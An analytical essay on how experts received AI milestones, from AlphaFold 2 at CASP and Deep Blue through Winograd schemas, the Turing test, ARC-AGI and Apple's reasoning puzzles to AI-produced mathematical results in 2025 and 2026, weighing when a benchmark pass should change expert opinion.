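Researchers who predict protein structures have tested their methods every two years since 1994 in an assessment called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out, or are about to, and send the teams only the sequences. The structures are unpublished, so no program can have them in its training data. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing which team made each one.

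The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so 70%, 90%, 96% and 100% would give a score of 89.

For about a decade up to 2016, the best teams typically scored around 40 on the hardest proteins. DeepMind, Google's AI company, entered its first AlphaFold system in 2018 and raised this to nearly 60. In 2020 its redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. John Moult, a founder of CASP, considered a score of about 90 roughly comparable to an experimental result. DeepMind's 2021 paper in Nature reports a typical error in backbone position of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best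 method.

Moult told Nature that "in some sense the problem is solved". According to Science, the organisers had wondered whether DeepMind was cheating. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, therefore set the system a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out for ten years, so there was no known answer to leak. AlphaFold 2's prediction allowed his team to make sense of its old X-ray data within half an hour.

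The Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. But people who followed CASP closely had a warning in 2018, when an outside company overtook the academic groups. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who worked on the same problem, wrote an essay about it that year. In 2020 he called the new result one of the most significant of his lifetime and expected many researchers to leave the field.

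Other scientists accepted the scores but objected to the word "solved". The structural biologist Stephen Curry pointed out that about a third of the predictions fell short of experimental accuracy, and that designing drugs often requires more precise positions than AlphaFold 2 provided. The system also had trouble with proteins whose shape depends on others bound to them. It predicted a single final shape for each protein, without showing how the protein moves or explaining how the chain folds. Some of its worst scores were on structures determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, though Moult thought the fault might lie in how experimenters had turned their measurements into a model.

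Another complaint was that outsiders could not use the system. DeepMind announced the result in November 2020 but did not publish the full method and code until July 2021. By then David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind also released a database of predicted structures, and within about a year it held more than 200 million of them. Biologists could then check predictions for the proteins they knew best.

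Later accounts often reduce this to a company solving a fifty-year-old problem in one contest. They leave out the 2018 advance and the work of thousands of experimenters who published the roughly 170,000 structures DeepMind used to train the system. They also leave out an earlier discovery that AlphaFold 2 relied on, that amino acids which change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, has probably reinforced the simpler account.

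### What the successes shared and *Perceptrons* lacked

| | *Perceptrons* | AlexNet and R-CNN | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Tasks chosen by the critics | ImageNet, then PASCAL VOC | CASP, held since 1994 |
| Margin | Proof for one layer, none for several | 15.3% errors against 26.2%; detection over 30% better | Typical error of 0.96 ångströms against 2.8 |
| Judges | No outside judge | Organisers who kept the ImageNet answers secret | Independent assessors |
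| Use by others | Theorems, but few easy problems left | Public code | Public code after seven and a half months |

Vision researchers and structural biologists had been judging their own work by these benchmarks, or ones like them. If they had dismissed the benchmarks after a neural network won, they would have had to discount many of their own results too. Rosenblatt's group had never agreed that parity and connectedness were good tests of a perceptron, so Block could reject them without contradicting himself.

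The large margins ruled out many minor explanations. Careful tuning or a lucky choice of settings might gain a team a percentage point, but could hardly have removed two fifths of the errors on ImageNet. Keeping the test answers secret also made cheating and contamination less likely. In terms of Bayes' rule, the margins and the secrecy both lowered the probability of such a result if the method was no better than its rivals.

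The theorems in *Perceptrons* were stronger evidence than a large margin, since they were certain and the book's opponents accepted them. But they were about single-layer networks, and the dispute was about what larger networks might do. Discrediting a whole approach is also harder than vindicating it, because one working system shows that the approach can succeed, while even a proven failure applies only to the versions someone has examined.

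Access to the method affected what researchers did next. Students could download AlexNet or R-CNN and improve on it, which gave even doubtful researchers a reason to try. Minsky later said that he and Papert had finished all the easy problems about perceptrons and left nothing for students to do. A young researcher who admired their book *Perceptrons* would have found it easier to work on something else.

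In both positive cases, at least one leading doubter also tried the method on their own problem. Malik's group adapted AlexNet to object detection, and Lupas chose a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to solve. Both could judge the outcome from their own experience, without relying on the winners to choose a fair test.

Three famous cases cannot show that a trusted test and a large margin are enough to change a field. Historians remember AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 because experts did change their minds, and other results with both features may have had little effect. Each success also depended on more than one result. It took R-CNN and many replications, as well as AlexNet, to persuade the doubters, and by 2020 the first AlphaFold had already shown structural biologists that rapid progress was possible.

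## Tests named in advance as decisive

Experts have repeatedly said that a machine would need real understanding to pass a certain test of intelligence, and then, once a machine passed it, said that the machine did not understand. By contrast, when AlphaFold 2 won CASP, structural biologists did not decide that CASP had been measuring the wrong thing.

Optimists about AI call this moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard once someone has met it. The complaint dates back to at least 1979, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the rule that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The experts usually reply that they learned the test had never measured what they thought it did.

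### Telling the two explanations apart

An expert who gives this defence is raising their estimate of how likely a system without the ability is to pass. Suppose the expert thinks that a system with common sense would pass a test 90% of the time, and a system without it 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 18, enough to raise the expert's credence that the system has common sense from 10% to 67%. If the expert then decides that a system without common sense would pass 60% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the credence rises only to 14%. The defence therefore depends on whether the expert has good grounds for changing 5% to 60%.

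Some signs that they do:

- Someone raised the objection before any machine had passed.
- The machine fails at related tasks that anyone with the ability could do, or a system that plainly lacks the ability gets a similar score.
- The expert admits to having been wrong about the test, and says what result would be convincing now.

An expert who discounts a pass may still take a failure seriously. For example, someone who doesn't know how a knight moves can't be a chess master, though knowing this isn't enough to be one. How much a machine's failure on a test reveals depends on whether a system with the ability being tested might have failed too.

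### Chess

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quotes Hofstadter's 1979 speculation that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

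Chess programs improved steadily. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, but after two machines defeated grandmasters in 1989 the goal seemed within reach. IBM then built Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions a second. In February 1996 Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2, as Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* recounts. It won the rematch in May 1997.

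After the opening game in 1996, Hofstadter told The New York Times that it was a watershed but had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. He changed his opinion of chess rather than of such machines: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

Hofstadter admitted his mistake, and there was good evidence for his new view, although dropping the standard just as a machine was about to meet it looks like moving the goalposts. Davis points out that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Deep Blue beat the champion without general intelligence, which refuted Hofstadter's claim that unbeatable chess requires it. To keep the claim, he would have had to call Deep Blue generally intelligent, which hardly anyone believed.

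Davis is easier to fault. After the 1996 match, he wrote that Kasparov's win proved the power of abstraction, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game and found the machine's weaknesses. He added that the essential point would remain even if the next machine won. But if Kasparov's win supported this view, a loss should have counted at least a little against it.

Hofstadter's later recollection is also incomplete. In a 2013 profile in The Atlantic, he said it had been self-evident to him as a young researcher that he did not want to pass off a program's trickery as intelligence. That may be true, but in 1979 he had also expected the trickery to lose. (Language models later changed his mind about AI much more thoroughly than Deep Blue did.)

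### Winograd schemas

Davis later helped to develop the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that was supposed to be much harder to pass by brute force. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010, inspired by an example from Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A reader seems to need some knowledge of councils, protests and violence to work out who "they" are.

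The examiner shows the machine one randomly chosen sentence from each of many such pairs. Because the two sentences in a pair differ by only a word or two, any clue in the rest of the sentence points to the same answer in both. A program that always picks the nearest noun will be right half the time on average. The rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is too easy, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

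Levesque argued that the Winograd Schema Challenge was a better test of understanding than Turing's, because it was easy to mark and hard to game. In a 2016 contest, no system did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score, 57.1%, to 2018. By May 2019 Kocijan's system had reached 72.5%, and in November another reached 90.1%. These systems were language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, with some extra training on similar questions.

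Kocijan and colleagues, who include Gary Marcus and two of the test's developers, concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence". They also found several of the test's rules too vague to apply. For example, the ban on word association did not specify which body of text to count associations in.

There is a strong case that Kocijan and colleagues learned something, because they publish warnings they had been given years before and say that the critics were right. People who are merely protecting their opinions seldom do that. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system.

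However, they may have conceded too much. Hofstadter had expected tricks that worked only on this narrow kind of problem, but the method that succeeded was extremely general. Some researchers had suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their answers, and Kocijan and colleagues still thought in 2022 that explanations might reveal how deeply a system understands. Today's models explain such answers easily, so anyone who adopted that standard now has to revise their view more than someone who relied only on the original scores.

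### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It got 88% to 90% of the Winograd questions right without special training on them. OpenAI found that 45% of the questions overlapped with the training text, but the score on the others was less than three points lower. GPT-3 could also translate, answer trivia questions and do simple arithmetic, often after seeing only a few examples in the prompt. Its score therefore suggested that the 2019 results had come from something broader than a trick for interpreting pronouns.

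Opinions were mixed. The GPT-3 paper won an award at NeurIPS that year, and the writer Gwern Branwen argued that models would keep gaining abilities as they grew. But in July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much". In August Marcus and Davis published a list of absurd answers in MIT Technology Review and concluded that GPT-3 did not know what it was talking about. AI researchers as a group seem to have changed their views little, since their forecast for human-level AI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys.

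Anyone with access to GPT-3 in 2020 could see that it did a little of everything, but part of its importance lay in how much the next few models would improve, which nobody could know yet. The examples that Marcus and Davis collected described GPT-3 accurately but were a poor guide to its successors. It was reasonable in 2020 to doubt that larger models would fix such mistakes, though that doubt turned out to be wrong, and by 2023 it was no longer reasonable to keep citing them.

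People now tend to remember GPT-3 as weaker than it was, which makes later progress look more sudden. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, who was defending language models against their critics, wrote in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that GPT-3 "could barely do 2-digit arithmetic". OpenAI had measured its accuracy at 100% on two-digit addition and about 80% on three-digit addition when the prompt included a few examples. Chan may have been thinking of prompts without examples, but GPT-3 still scored 77% on two-digit addition that way.

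### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that within about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games played with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge talked to a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes. Some models also got instructions to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

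| AI system | Judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

GPT-4.5 easily passed by Turing's own figure, because judges were right only 27% of the time. Yet the results are good evidence that the game does not measure intelligence. Judges found GPT-4o, which could write essays and computer programs, no more convincing than ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score, though this cannot have made the model more intelligent. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some correctly identified the machine because it knew too much.

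The objection is also much older than the result. Jones and Bergen cite critics who argued from 1964 onwards that human judges are too easy to fool, and Levesque devised his schemas partly because obviously unintelligent chatbots had won contests based on Turing's game. Some people set stricter terms well before any machine came close. Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, for example, agreed on two-hour interviews for a bet they made in 2002. An expert who dismissed the game in 2025 was therefore usually repeating an established view, but that does not excuse those who had said that no language model could sustain a human-seeming conversation.

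Jones and Bergen think the game is still important because it measures whether a machine can take a person's place without anyone noticing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a later trial in Finnish, where the language and culture were expected to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the result is also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong.

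### ARC-AGI

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wrote that a program with human-level scores should be able to learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He also listed the test's weaknesses, including that nobody had established its validity.

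GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump and said people would have to update their intuitions about AI. He also said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted that it would score under 30% on the next version of the test, where a smart person could get over 95%. He wrote that AGI would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

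Chollet handled this well. He had admitted the test's limits five years earlier, he credited o3 with a new ability, and he offered a prediction and a new standard. He also had separate evidence that the puzzles were too easy to beat by brute force, since a combination of low-compute programs from a public contest could already score 81%.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the public version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on it. A year later it was almost saturated, according to the blogger ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measuring "passive fluid intelligence". The third, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. Early scores on it were 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

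Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the tests. At its highest setting, the model needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. It still does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals. It had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

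ARC Prize replaces its tests openly and on principle, so it isn't quite moving the goalposts. Each version is meant to capture what people can still do and AI cannot, so a score near zero at launch partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks. How long each version lasted is more informative. The first took AI about five years, the second about one, and the third less than nine months. A sceptic who cited each low score as a sign of a lasting barrier has been wrong three times. These results don't refute the narrower claim that a pass would fall short of AGI.

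The best models still fail at some simple-looking tasks. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) asked models to place a ball so that it would set off a chain of collisions and reach a goal. On the two hardest levels, GPT-6 Astra by itself had success rates of 6% and 0%. After AI experimented and wrote down reusable lessons, those rates rose to 100% and 76%. Chollet's standard may not have been met yet, but this kind of failure can disappear without a new model.

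### Apple's puzzles

Sceptics have also treated single results as decisive. In June 2025 a team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
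- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and on the hardest both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy fell to zero, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable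 reasoning".

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs", though he conceded many people also fail with eight disks. Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

Chan reran the Hanoi puzzle and found a more mundane explanation for some of the failures. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the list of moves was too long to work out by hand, give the correct method, and then write a wrong list without reasoning about it. At 15 disks the answer has 32,767 moves, more than any of the tested models could output. River Crossing had a worse problem, because Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to solve puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

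Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made some of the same points and asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. Most of the programs worked, in a small number of trials. Many people shared this reply as a refutation, but Lawsen, who had written it with Anthropic's Claude, later said that it was a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. The optimists who passed it on had been no more careful than the sceptics who celebrated Apple's paper. (Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, however.)

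Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They defended the rest by pointing out that models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within their output limits. With eight disks, the first mistake came around move 40 of 255. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an independent replication, partly supported their findings. The Decoder reported that performance collapsed at eight disks even when models could solve the Hanoi puzzle in stages. But the models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Shojaee and colleagues say that the larger boat these crossings need makes the puzzle a poor test of planning.

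A sudden collapse can occur without a sudden failure of reasoning, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Even a small, constant chance of error per move therefore produces a steep drop. The table shows the chance of a perfect list of moves at two levels of accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
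| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Real models are less regular than this. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a formula based on independent slips fit the data badly, and that one in which small errors build up until they cross a threshold fit better. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a model that began a seven-disk puzzle correctly and then lost track of where the disks were. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated planning from execution by giving models the full plan for keeping a running total. Small models that were nearly perfect at one step still failed within a few dozen steps, partly because having their earlier mistakes in context made further mistakes more likely. Reasoning models mostly avoided this. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps, and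 Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

A system that can reason might well fail Apple's Hanoi test, as most people would if they had to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. Optimists who said the models should be allowed to write a program instead were changing the standard, but they had evidence that the old one measured careful copying more than reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a maths teacher who sets an integral wants to see whether the student understands it, and would learn nothing from software that produces the answer. But a student who wrote that software would have shown considerable understanding, which weakens the comparison.

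The best evidence for Apple's view comes from the smallest puzzle, a river crossing with three pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not solve it, though it takes only 11 moves and the model could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Neither output limits nor accumulated errors explain that failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of the crossing, so the model may have relied on familiarity. This was a real weakness in an early 2025 model. Some weaker models still struggle with such puzzles. Chandra and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, solved only 26% of their Hanoi puzzles unaided.

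Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, stood by the paper after the replies. He could still rely on its measurements, but the claim of "fundamental barriers" needed further argument. Chan asks anyone who claims such a limit to explain why it would survive further progress, and Apple's paper gave little reason to think this one would. Five months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. Its designers supplied the strategy, gave each move to a separate call to a language model, and had several calls vote on the answer. The result is little evidence of whether the model could have found the strategy itself, but it showed that long lists of moves were no longer a barrier.

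## How mathematicians received the AI results of 2025 and 2026

When AI solves an open mathematical problem, mathematicians can't easily say the test was badly designed. They chose the problem themselves, often decades earlier, and they agree on what counts as a solution. In the 16 months from July 2025, AI went from school contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis. Critics at first doubted that AI could do research, but by the end they were arguing mostly about what its proofs were worth and who deserved credit.

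### A contest and a literature search

Few mathematicians had expected AI to reach the olympiad scores of July 2025 so soon, but the usual response was that contests are not research. As Quanta Magazine pointed out, olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. The objection was fair, and by the same reasoning a solution to an unsolved problem would be harder to dismiss.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. He was relying on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, which listed a problem as "open" if Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers with solutions that Bloom had missed. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

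The "open" label on an Erdős problem was weak evidence that the problem was unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those had been solved years earlier. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it shows that a model can search the literature, which few sceptics denied.

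Two amateurs soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used AI to solve Problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. By 4 January they had a proof of Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one. They had learned to mislead GPT-5.2 about how easy a problem was, because it made little progress when they told it the problem was unsolved.

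As more solutions followed, some people concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and had remained unsolved only because nobody had tried them. Bloom responded on 16 April 2026 by listing ten problems that mathematicians had studied hard for decades. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them.

### The unit-distance counterexample

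Suppose someone marks *n* points on a flat sheet. How many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart? In a square grid with unit spacing, there are nearly 2*n* such pairs. In 1946 Erdős found that choosing a longer distance in the grid gives more pairs. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives nearly 8*n* pairs. Using √1105 instead doubles the number of pairs, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways.

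Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways are larger and need a larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was about *n*^(4/3).

OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians. Noga Alon of Princeton writes that probably everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $300 for a solution in 1982 and later $500. But he believed the conjecture was true, and most people who worked on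 it tried to prove it.

The model's proof generalises Erdős's grid, in which each point corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1. Erdős stayed within this number system and used more and more primes to build numbers like 65 and 1105. The model instead used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems. In the systems it chose, each of those primes splits into more factors as the system grows, and combining the factors in different ways produces a rapidly growing number of steps of length one. A theorem from the 1960s guarantees that infinitely many suitable systems exist. When plotted on the plane, the resulting *n* points have at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs at unit distance, for a fixed ε > 0.

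In the example that Alon and colleagues work out, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n*^(1+ε) is twice as large as *n* only when *n* has roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits. The result still refutes the conjecture, which is about what happens as *n* grows without limit. Mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks.

When the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers heard the news on a video call, he mistakenly thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. Gowers could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea. In Bayesian terms, the disproof was weaker evidence of deep insight because a model without such insight was more likely to produce a disproof than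 a proof. He still would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

Bloom also said that a proof would have impressed him more. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to refute what Erdős believed, persist with unfamiliar number systems and know the relevant theory. Daniel Litt, who had been cautious about the olympiad scores, called the counterexample the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, not just as a sign of what was coming.

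Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believed that the same group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one. Nobody can test that, and Jacob Tsimerman's experience is some evidence against it. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems and thought of letting them grow, but found the idea too daunting to pursue. Will Sawin explains that the idea was unattractive because the natural generalisation gives Erdős's old bound again in any one fixed system, so there is no hint that larger systems would help. Wood's stronger point is that, without the AI proof, nobody had a reason to bring those experts together.

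None of the nine doubted the proof was correct. Wood warned that the proof did not show how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong, and that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that the only listed author was OpenAI, although one person had run the model and two others had checked its proof. Bloom thought some geometers would be disappointed by how little they had learned about geometry. But he and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

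### The Jacobian conjecture and ten more results

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²), and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of this kind undoes the first.

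On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables that Claude Fable 5 had found. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes him thanking his "close friend Fable" for "working during the World Cup final". Anyone with algebra software could check the formula by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Nobody had to trust Anthropic, so there was little to dispute about correctness. The mood two days later is clear from the Fortune headline *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026).

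On 1 August OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems. One solution was the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is a system of symmetries, and it is sofic if shuffles of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as one likes. Another result concerned parties at which each pair of guests is linked in one of *k* ways. With two ways, six guests are needed to guarantee that some three are all linked in the same way. Astra proved that the number needed grows faster than exponentially as *k* increases. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

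The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, found that some people reacted with anger and sadness and others with enthusiasm. Some were cautious, including the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics. That month, Scientific American reassured readers that the past week had brought the Riemann hypothesis no closer to a solution.

Mathematicians were meanwhile changing how they worked. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Part of the rise may reflect greater openness about using AI, but openness alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold increase in four months.

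### Navier–Stokes and the fight over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth, or whether some part of the fluid can speed up without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that such a speed-up can happen.

The method came largely from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They layer infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the total breaks down. Their flows needed an outside force to push the fluid, and adding the layers together made that force too irregular for the prize rules. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI assigned about 10,000 agents to this gap. The agents had a proof after 88 hours, and another model translated it into Lean in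 17 more.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same approach with Alpöge for about a year. In August they used AI to prove a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI admits that rumours of this result inspired its own attempt. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had benefited from his private prompts to its models, and said that the company had offered him sole authorship of a paper and wanted to leave Alpöge out. OpenAI denied all allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

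There was also a dispute about the problem itself. The official version allows a smooth outside force. Most experts write the equations without one because they had assumed it made no difference. The new proof depends on the force, and nobody knows whether the method can work without it. Some mathematicians may therefore say that OpenAI found a loophole. That would be harsh, since the published statement allows the force and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been using one openly for years. But the question is still open for fluids with no outside force.

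Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, was thrilled and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone and raised questions about authorship, credit and access to the tools. Buckmaster compared the solution to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Even people who were furious with OpenAI seemed to accept that AI had done something very difficult.

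### Hundreds of papers in one day

OpenAI's release of 6 October covered 372 problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of them fully and special cases of another 27%. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, so it claimed to have fully solved roughly 6% of them. The release included complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, but when the paper was written, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

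For *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the blog Proofs and Prompts invited mathematicians to send in their first reactions. Tim Santens writes that one result, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that two "deeply creative" solutions to very different problems used a trick from his own papers. Xiaolei Wu saw nearly all the major open problems in group theory in the section on that field. He had expected this day to come, but perhaps a year later. He also noticed people insisting that the problems solved in their own fields had not been so important, and said he had already passed that stage.

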